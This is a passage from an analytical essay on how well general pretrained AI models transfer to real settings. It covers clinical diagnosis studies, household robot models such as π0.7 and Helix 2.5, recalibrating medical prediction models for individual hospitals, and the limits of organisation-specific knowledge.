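In other studies from 2026, general models performed at least as well as doctors on real cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe one in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 diagnosed real emergency department cases better than attending physicians at every stage. But it was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that are most dangerous to miss, and it worked from notes that clinicians had already written.

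Breda and colleagues avoided that problem by using the patients' own words. Doctors read 517 of the Fitbit users' conversations with the model and wrote their own lists of likely diagnoses. The model's lists were more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). The model did about as well as the doctors when they felt confident and better when they were unsure. Because the doctors could not ask questions or examine anyone, the study compared only how well each interpreted the same conversation and did not test how well either would do in a clinic.

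Sivanathan and colleagues also discuss an autonomous system for online primary care. Its leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits in which the system was sufficiently confident, and in 87.0% of the visits that the confidence filter excluded. The researchers also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. A system that can identify its harder cases and pass them to a doctor is useful, but these exclusions make 96.3% a poor guide to how it would perform across all patients.

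The closest test to ordinary care took place at a Boston clinic in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, but Google had refined AMIE's instructions using clinicians' advice and practice conversations with simulated patients. These simulations helped developers prepare a system that worked with its first real patients, even though simulation had poorly predicted how the British public would use a chatbot.

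Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between its diagnoses and the doctors', or between the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. The doctors had received AMIE's conversation and list before seeing the patient, so AMIE may have influenced their diagnoses.

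A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With only 100 patients in the study, serious problems could still occur in up to about 3% of conversations. The clinic's staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study accepted only people with a single main complaint who spoke English and could use a computer.

The doctors' treatment plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. These qualities depend heavily on details of the clinic and the patient, such as which tests are available that day and what the patient can afford. The doctors could also see the patient, whereas AMIE had to plan from a text conversation.

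## Robots in unfamiliar homes and tasks

AMIE could plan a patient's treatment from text alone, but a household robot has to move real objects, and the web contains almost no record of how hard to grip a wet plate or when to let go of it. Robotics is therefore a stricter test of general training than law or medicine. Robot developers have responded by also collecting broad data on movement, and much of the recent progress seems to come from it.

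### From a camera image to a motor command

The usual design is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect pictures with text, and fine-tune it to produce actions. Google's RT-2 was an early example, described in a 2023 paper subtitled "Vision-language-action models transfer web knowledge to robotic control."

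One of the strongest models of 2026 is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence announced in April. According to *π0.7* (2026), the company's paper on the model, it works in a repeating cycle:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply the current view and a few frames from the previous seconds. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints.
2. The prompt names the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and the speed and quality wanted. It can include a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model draws.
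3. A vision-language model processes all this. It is Google's Gemma 3, with four billion weights, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A smaller network called the action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots.
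4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model plans again from new images.

Web data helps most with images and words. A model that has seen millions of captioned photographs can work out that "the object I would use to eat soup" is a spoon. But photographs of folded towels don't record how tightly anyone pinched the cloth. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, points out that a towel constantly changes shape and can bunch up or fall if one finger slips slightly. Timing is also a problem, because a robot keeps moving while its model computes. Physical Intelligence had to simulate delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training so that π0.7's movements would still join up smoothly.

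Developers can get some of the missing physical skill from simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller that trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions, and then worked directly on real robots. This kind of whole-body control seems to be an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about simulation, probably because engineers can model the physics of a robot's limbs much more accurately than the physics of a heap of laundry.

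### Web data or robot data

Physical Intelligence measured what different kinds of training data contributed to π0.5, its model from April 2025. Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model that each left out one kind of data, then tested them on familiar kinds of request and on requests outside the range of the training data:

| Data left out | Familiar requests: followed the instruction | Familiar requests: completed the task | Unfamiliar requests: followed the instruction |
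|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Captions, questions and other web data | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| Data from other types of robot in the company's earlier training set | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Data from stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Leaving out the web data made no real difference to performance on familiar requests but lowered it by 14 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. Leaving out the stationary robots' data, which came from other people's homes, lowered performance on unfamiliar requests by 61 points, even though those robots could not move around a room as the tested robot could. The comparison understates the value of the web, because every version still began with a vision-language model that had learned from web images. Still, the much larger drop without the other robots' data is strong evidence against the idea that a robot can learn household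 work mainly from the internet.

### Unfamiliar rooms and objects

Robot companies call any success "zero-shot" if the robot had no extra training for the case at hand. The term covers at least four situations: an object the robot has never handled, a room it has never entered, an instruction unlike those in its training data, or a task whose movements nobody has demonstrated to it. A robot that does well in one situation may fail in another.

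Among unfamiliar conditions, developers have tested new rooms most thoroughly. *π0.5* (2025) reports experiments only in places absent from the training data, using mock homes for the measurements and three real homes for the most realistic trial. In September 2026 Figure ran a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco, where the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. It completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The margin of error is about five percentage points, and somewhat more if some homes were much harder than others.

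To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. If tidying succeeded about as often as the average chore, and errors with each toy were independent, the robot must have handled about 96% of the toys correctly. The legal checklists showed a similar gap between success on single items and success on the whole task.

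The test covered new objects as well as new rooms. Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the data for those chores. The test did not cover new skills, because the robot had already trained on all three chores in other places.

Figure also trained an otherwise identical model on the chores alone, without broad pretraining, and it succeeded in 9% of trials. The improvement to 56% is one of the clearest measurements of what pretraining adds in a physical domain. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and, unlike a language model, learned from Index, Figure's collection of data on people's physical activities. Figure says Index grows by roughly 50,000 hours of human activity a day. The previous model, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. Because Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had no pretraining, the 47-point gain shows that pretraining on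 recordings of human activity works much better than no pretraining, but not whether it works better than pretraining on web images.

Figure's comparison of Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 bears more directly on how much on-site experience pretraining can replace. Helix 02 needed data from the site where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much data to learn the chores, none of it from the 30 homes, and matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site.

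### Unfamiliar instructions

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using 14 scenarios with three to six instructions each. π0.7 followed substantially more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. All the models could put a spoon to the left of a fork, but π0.7 was much better at unusual requests such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate.

A more demanding test used instructions that contradicted the training data. The company's robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A model that had only learned what usually happens in such a scene would ignore an instruction to do the reverse and tidy up as normal. Earlier models struggled with this, and π0.7 did much better. In a second test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, but its data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. It succeeded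 only with the generated pictures of the next step. The image model had learned from web-scale data, so general pretraining supplied something that the robot data lacked.

General language models can also help with planning. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes an entry in a 2026 competition in simulated housework. The entry used a robot model based on π0.5 for most tasks, but handed 14 to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some tasks that the robot model could not. The paper calls this practical in simulation, where the agent can use tools for hours. A real robot has less time to plan in the middle of a task, such as when it is holding a full pan.

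### Unfamiliar physical skills

New skills are the hardest of the four for a model to learn from general data, and the most informative results on them come from π0.7. The model could press the plunger on a French press, scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, although Physical Intelligence had not collected data for any of these tasks. When the company removed the most varied fifth of its robot data, the model did much worse on such tasks than one trained without a random fifth. The variety of the data therefore helped independently of its amount, as Amodei would expect.

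Longer tasks did not work from a single request. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company used the recorded instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task about as well without a coach. The robot still needed some teaching on the new task, but only spoken instructions, which are much easier to give than controlling every movement remotely.

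It is hard to be sure that the task was new. After a long search, the company found two episodes in its data in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related recordings in a public dataset. These looked quite different from the test, but the *π0.7* paper concedes that with so much training data, nobody can say definitively which tasks are unseen.

The best evidence of a skill carrying over comes from a test on a different robot. Physical Intelligence had collected shirt-folding data on a small two-armed robot, then had its model π0.7 try the task on a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry data. Operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to hold the fabric against the table, but π0.7 made the large arms grasp from directly above, which suited their reach. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators succeeded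 80.6% of the time when folding a shirt with those arms for the first time. The result is relevant to Byrnes's point about people operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice, though π0.7 had trained on the large arms doing other work.

Across all the tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It therefore failed at least twice as often in unfamiliar cases, and four times as often in some.

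Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, is much better at some physical tasks than others. Constantin's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) reported that dexterity still lagged when the previous version appeared in July. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking a hanging mug off its hook, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains for one generation, but they measure dexterity, not how the robot would handle a task it had never practised. A person who can close a toolbox can almost always use a dustpan, so success at one task tells us less about a robot's other abilities than about a person's.

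### Small changes to the scene

Robots can also fail at a familiar task because of a change that a person would hardly notice. Researchers study this with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to *See What Matters* (2026), current models have nearly reached the maximum score on the original version. LIBERO-Plus keeps the tasks but varies the scene in seven ways. The table shows the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports them, and of a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026):

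| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | Newer model, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Position of objects | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Position of the camera | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 31.9% | 66.0% |

The models cope well with changes in appearance, which are also common in web images. They do worst when the geometry changes. Suppose a model has learned to reach towards a certain part of the image, and someone bumps the camera, turning it five degrees. A mug one metre away now appears about nine centimetres from where it was, which is roughly its own width, so the gripper misses. A person would recognise that the view had moved, but the model is unlikely to learn this if every training example came from the same camera position.

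The gap has narrowed but not closed. Across all the changes, the older model OpenVLA had a success rate of only 15.6%, compared with about 70% for OpenVLA-OFT. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5. But a good average can include near-total failure on one kind of change. The paper's new model fell by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved, although rewording the instruction barely affected it.

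*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a recent model from Nvidia, with progressively more severe changes and found similar weaknesses. Success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further. Growing errors in the robot's information about the position of its own hand reduced success from 59.5% to 16.5%. Paraphrasing the instruction made no difference, but typing errors lowered success from 61% to 42.5%. This is surprising for a system built on a language model, and fine-tuning on a small set of neatly written commands may have weakened the model's ability to handle such errors. The severity scale is imperfect, since GR00T did better as the testers added more distracting objects.

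Tests like LIBERO-Plus probably make robots look more fragile than the best ones are in real rooms. Their results depend on the narrow training set as well as on pretraining, and a humanoid walking around a home already sees everything from changing angles. In Figure's test, the objects and the robot started in a different arrangement in every trial. But anyone can run LIBERO-Plus, whereas Figure, Google and Physical Intelligence each tested their own robots on tasks they chose. Helix 2.5's 56% and π0.7's 60% to 80% aren't comparable, because the chores and the pass rules differ. An outside group would have to test all three companies' robots in the same homes to find out which copes best with unfamiliar surroundings.

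### What robots learn from their own attempts

A robot that only imitates people copies their hesitations and seldom sees how to recover from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence addressed this in November 2025 with π∗0.6, a version of π0.6 that also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. The method, called RECAP, appears in *π∗0.6* (2025), and *ExToken* (2026) gives a compact account of it:

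1. The robot attempts the task, and people sometimes take over to correct it. The developer keeps these records, including the failures, together with ordinary demonstrations.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from the records to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out from any given moment.
3. Each action receives a score called its advantage, A, which is the expected result after that action minus the result expected before it. If A exceeds a threshold, the action gets the label "good".
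4. The VLA model trains on all the actions with their labels. At work, the developer asks it for good ones.
5. The improved robot makes more attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If a robot spills coffee because it tilted a jug too early, the tilt is labeled bad, but the careful grasp before it can still be labeled good. The model can therefore learn from a failed attempt without copying the mistake.

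The company says the resulting model can double a robot's throughput on tasks such as making espresso (Hernández Dalas, 2025, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*). Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it combines speed and reliability. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 60% of them has a throughput of 12. It could reach 24 by making 40 attempts at the same success rate, or by making 30 and succeeding in 80%. Doubling throughput is a large gain from practice for a model that already had broad pretraining and demonstrations of the task.

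Results from the successor, π0.7, suggest that one group of robots can do this practice for the rest. Physical Intelligence added the recordings from π∗0.6's training to the new general model's training data. Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 matched the specialised versions at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. When the company left out recordings of robots working on their own, π0.7 did significantly worse on all of these tasks, so the practice was still necessary.

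Labels for speed and quality also let the model learn from mediocre demonstrations. The company trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry demonstrations, and on all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the company added worse demonstrations, but without labels the extra data could make the model worse. This matters for deployment because a working robot produces many slow and clumsy attempts along with the good ones.

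Robots in paid work still need help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (February 2026) reported that π0.6 ran a laundry robot at a cleaning business without assistance 92% of the time. At that rate, the robot would need about 38 minutes of human attention in an eight-hour shift. Gemini Robotics 2.5, working with a second Google model that tracked the overall job, sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

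### Which kinds of novelty still require practice

With broad pretraining, robots can now handle most unfamiliar objects and ordinary rewordings of instructions, and web data helps most with these. They can only partly cope with unfamiliar rooms. With no data from the home, the success rate on whole chores was 56%, compared with 9% for the same training without Index. That is still far too low to leave the robot unsupervised. Whether a robot can perform a new skill depends on how closely it resembles skills the robot already has. A robot can often wipe an object it has never wiped before, but it still needs coaching through a five-minute job with an unfamiliar appliance.

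The results go against the strongest claim for pretraining, that developers can skip domain data altogether. Robots improved when companies recorded enormous amounts of physical activity, and π0.5 lost most of its ability to follow unfamiliar requests when it was trained without data from other homes. There is much more support for the claim that developers can skip most field data. Practice in one place now improves robots elsewhere, and Helix 2.5 needed less data than its predecessor to reach the same standard.

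On-site practice still helps most with the last few per cent of failures and with the geometry of a particular installation, such as where the cameras sit and where the arm starts. Physical Intelligence's product reflects this. The company says that since October 2026, customers in its test programme have been able to upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models for their robots.

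## Fitting a general model to one site

A bumped camera can make a robot miss a mug that it grasps reliably elsewhere. Similarly, a medical model that is accurate on average across many hospitals can fail at one of them because that hospital sees the disease less often, uses different equipment, records measurements in its own way or has too few nurses to respond to every alert.

### What an alert is worth

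Suppose a model catches 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 100 with it and 900 without. The model raises 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so half of its alerts are correct. If only 2% have the disease, it raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 15.5% are correct. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, but in the second, doctors spend most of their alert-checking time on false alerts.

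Predicted probabilities have the same problem, and there is a standard correction for it. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of those odds. If π_train is the share of positive cases in the training data and π_local is the share at the new site, then

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

If a model trained where 10% of patients had the disease estimates a patient's risk at 50%, the corrected log-odds at a hospital where 2% have it are 0 + 2.197 − 3.892 = −1.695. This gives a probability of 15.5%, the same figure as in the count of alerts.

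The correction is valid if the two sites differ only in how common the disease is. Patients with the disease must have the same range of symptoms and test results at both sites, and so must patients without it. The correction fails if the new hospital gets milder cases or defines the disease differently. As in the spam example, detecting either problem requires labelled local cases. If the assumption holds, the only local figure needed is the disease rate. If 20 of 1,000 sampled past patients had the disease, the estimated rate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points.

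In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. They trained each model on data from three American medical centres and applied it to a fourth. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of infections that were resistant. In the five comparisons where the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the correction reduced the average error from 0.061 to 0.037 and helped in four. The test slightly favoured the correction because it used the fourth centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would in practice have to estimate from earlier cases.

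### Recording habits and tired nurses

Medical records reflect what staff do as well as how ill the patients are. A worried nurse takes measurements more often, so a model can learn that frequent measurement is a bad sign. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that using such patterns slightly improved predictions of death in intensive care, but that the benefit shrank as the researchers removed measurements from the test records. Retraining on records with similar gaps restored the benefit. Without such retraining, a hospital that measures less often because it is short of staff might get risk estimates that are too low.

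Hospitals also differ in how many alerts their staff can handle. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but points out that even accurate alerts are disruptive when resources are short. Penda relaxed its red warnings for much the same reason.

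### Epic's sepsis model

The Michigan alerts came from the Epic sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a warning about pre-release tests. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

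Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 70 would involve sepsis, and the model would catch about 23 of them while raising about 190 alerts.

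Adjusting for the base rate would not have fixed this, because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The main problem was what Epic had trained the model to predict. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted.

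Narayanan and Kapoor add that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They call this a feature from the future that would not be available in deployment. The prescription does enter the record in deployment, but only after the doctor suspects an infection, when an alert is of little use. In a test on old records, this input makes the model look better than it is. Epic could probably have found the fault in its own archive by discarding every score the model produced after treatment began, so the fault is weak evidence that developers need field experience.

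The variation between hospitals is stronger evidence that they need local data. In outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It beat the first version at every site, but its results still varied:

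| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are correct at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms if it had used Michigan's cut-off of 14. Differences in sepsis rates explain only part of the variation. MetroHealth had less than a third of Oregon's sepsis rate, but its alerts were correct almost as often. This was because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 12% in Oregon. With Oregon's false-alarm rate, only about 8% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

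Laboratory routines also mattered. The model is unreliable in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Because every site had tuned the model in advance, the results don't show how much the tuning helped.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing the images to specialists, who typically replied within one to two weeks. The system could assess the images during the visit.

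The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

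The system was still good at reading eyes. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme and found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible if the patient can easily return. The threshold for rejecting images suited a clinic with better light and patients who lived nearby, and taking a camera to the site would have revealed the mismatch sooner than adding training data.

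Neither Epic's model nor Google's was a broadly pretrained language model, so the size of their failures is a poor guide to how well a current general model would perform. A language model can adapt to some local conditions through written instructions, as Penda's did. But the base-rate arithmetic applies to any system that raises alerts. The antibiotic problem could also recur, because "started on antibiotics" in an old note would give a language model the same unfair hint that Epic's regression had. Better pretraining also would not fix dim rooms or slow connections.

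### Moving a foundation model between hospitals

Several groups have since tested whether a pretrained medical model reduces the local data a hospital needs. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) used a model trained to predict the next event in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They tested it at a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median patient age was seven, and at a Boston hospital, where it was 56. They compared it with locally trained conventional models on eight tasks, such as predicting death or a long stay.

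The Stanford model, with only a simple final layer trained on local cases, had an average AUROC of 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston. The local models scored 0.855 and 0.807, but these differences could have been due to chance. After further pretraining on each hospital's own records, the Stanford model reached 0.901 and 0.848, which were significantly better. It then needed 128 labelled examples per task, fewer than 1% of those available, to match the local models trained on all of them.

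The figure of 128 leaves out a good deal of local data:

- The further pretraining used the hospital's unlabelled records. To match a foundation model built from scratch on site, it took about 160,000 patients in Toronto and 116,000 in Boston.
- Guo and colleagues kept the full set of labelled cases for choosing the model's settings, on the assumption that a hospital would have them anyway.
- Half of the 128 examples were normally positive. About 0.6% of the Toronto admissions ended in death, so finding 64 deaths would mean searching some 11,000 admissions.

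All of this came from archived records, and no hospital had to use the model on patients first. The result is good evidence that pretraining reduces the need for labels, and that past records can provide much of the information needed to fit the model to a hospital. This approach would help less at a newly opened hospital, or for an outcome that nobody has been recording.

The same Stanford model helped less at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, that had plenty of its own data. Nicora, Negri and colleagues used it to predict the length of 81,371 hospital stays (*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, 2026). It explained 70.5% of the variation, compared with 68.5% for a local model that counted the codes in each patient's record, and it did slightly worse than counts in oncology and rehabilitation. They could match 98% of the Italian diagnosis codes to the model's vocabulary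 but only 36% of the drug codes. A hospital may therefore need to translate its records first, which takes staff time but no experience with the model.

Pretraining helps more when a hospital has little data or uses a model without retraining it. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) tested models on 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems. When models were moved to another system, AUROC fell by an average of 0.025 for the pretrained models and 0.079 for a conventional method. The advantage of training on several systems together shrank as each institution's own data grew. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern of diminishing returns with Python.

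### Does calibration travel as well as accuracy?

Guo and colleagues also reported low calibration errors, between 0.005 and 0.007, but they had trained the final layer on local outcomes. For the versions trained on about 128 examples, half of them positive, they had to adjust the predicted risks to the hospital's true outcome rate, using the same correction as above with a training rate of 50%. Their results therefore show that calibration is easy to restore with local labels, but they don't show that a model stays calibrated at a new site without them.

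*PRISM* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It tested pathology foundation models on tissue slides from five hospitals that all used the same definition of a positive case. The standard deviation across receiving hospitals was 0.008 for average AUROC and 0.043 for calibration error. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a hospital could rely more on a model's ranking of cases than on its stated probabilities.

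Developers often adjust an overconfident model by dividing its log-odds by a single number, called the temperature, which they fit on labelled cases. In *PRISM*, a temperature fitted at the original hospital made calibration at the new hospital worse than no adjustment in 16% of tests. In another set of transfers, where the hospitals' labels also had different meanings, it did so in 61%.

A model can sometimes rank cases well at a new site with almost no local data. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a model for classifying stomach tissue needed only ten unlabelled slides to adjust to a new hospital's images. Without any, its AUROC fell by only 0.002. But unlabelled slides cannot show where a hospital's pathologists set the boundaries between grades. *CalibCause* (2026) found this kind of difference in grading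 diabetic eye disease. On a dataset absent from training, the model's agreement with the correct grades (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.524, compared with 0.746 for a model that had trained on data from that source. Adjusting the grade boundaries to fit 200 labelled local images raised agreement to 0.597, closing about a third of the gap.

Very small calibration sets can also look more useful than they are. *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026) adapted a model to new sites with a handful of annotated patients and got stable results whichever patients the researchers chose. These results were better than those with randomly shuffled labels in the children's data but not in the adults' data, so the stability in the adults' data is not evidence that the model learned anything from the annotated patients.

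Recalibration also works only if the model's ranking is already useful. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood-pressure model that explained about 25% of the variation at its original institution but did worse elsewhere than guessing the average. After recalibration, it explained 2% of the variation elsewhere. A hospital that gets similar results on its own archived data should reject the model rather than adjust it.

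If a model ranks patients well, the time needed for local calibration depends largely on the hospital's size. A hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases to confirm, to within five percentage points, that a cut-off catches 60% of them. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, 370 cases correspond to nearly 17,000 encounters, or about two months of MetroHealth's records. A hospital with the same rate and 5,000 encounters a year would need more than three years of records. It would probably do better to start with a cut-off from several similar hospitals and adjust it as its own cases accumulate.

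## Knowledge that exists only inside an organisation

A hospital can set an alert threshold by counting cases in its own records. But much of what a new employee has to learn can't be worked out by counting, such as which of two customer databases the finance team trusts or which supplier will deliver on a Sunday.

Some of this local knowledge is written down but private. Some is unwritten, although at least one person knows it. The rest is unknown to everyone until somebody tries something and sees what happens. An AI system with access to a company's files and software has to get each kind in a different way:

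| Local knowledge | Example | How a connected AI system can get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written but private | The discount in a customer's contract | Search files, messages and databases | Permission, and finding the right file among hundreds |
| Unwritten but known to someone | Which database the finance team trusts | Ask staff, or infer it from their past decisions | Noticing that something is missing |
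| Known to nobody yet | How long a new engine can run between overhauls | Run a trial and record the result | Trials take time, and some do harm |

### Two older arguments about local knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner could never have all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. A planner has to rely on statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and a steamer may have sailed before anyone compiles the statistics. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

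A developer who tried to put every firm's local knowledge into one model's weights would be in the position of Hayek's central planner. Training ends months before the model is used, so the weights can't include which steamer is half empty today. A copy of a general model that can read the shipping office's current messages is much closer to Hayek's "man on the spot". His argument is therefore a good reason to expect that models will always need local information, but not that they will need years of local experience.

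Knowledge held inside an organisation can be expensive to transfer, even when both sides cooperate. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of transferring it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. In 26 international technology transfers cited in the paper, passing on know-how took between 2% and 59% of each project's budget, averaging 19%.

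On this definition, stickiness depends partly on who wants the information. Written knowledge is much less sticky for a model that reads quickly, and Patel grants that a truly humanlike AI worker could read a firm's entire Slack and Drive in minutes. But it wouldn't find what nobody thought to write down. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who says a copy of another laboratory's gravity-wave detector might fail because the original team's technician always weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal and nobody mentioned it.

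It can also be hard to know which information to pass on. When engineers investigated the 27 faults in circuit-board machines described earlier, no single fact they needed from the factory was very hard to pass on, but they could not tell which facts they needed without working on the problem there. They switched between the factory and their laboratory, two to three hours away, about twice per fault on average and up to seven times.

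### A training run for one laboratory's slides

Patel's example of the biologist who distinguishes macrophages from similar-looking dots is mainly about the effort of automating a task. A classifier could probably learn to do this, but building one for a single laboratory might not be worthwhile.

A hypothetical example shows when Patel would be right. Suppose an engineer spends a week, at a cost of $5,000, collecting labelled images and training a classifier. The classifier saves thirty seconds per cell for a biologist who earns $60 an hour, which is worth 50 cents. The project breaks even after 10,000 cells. If the laboratory changes its stain after 4,000, it has lost $3,000. Von Hippel's paper gives the general rule that the incentive to make information easy to transfer grows with the number of times people will reuse it.

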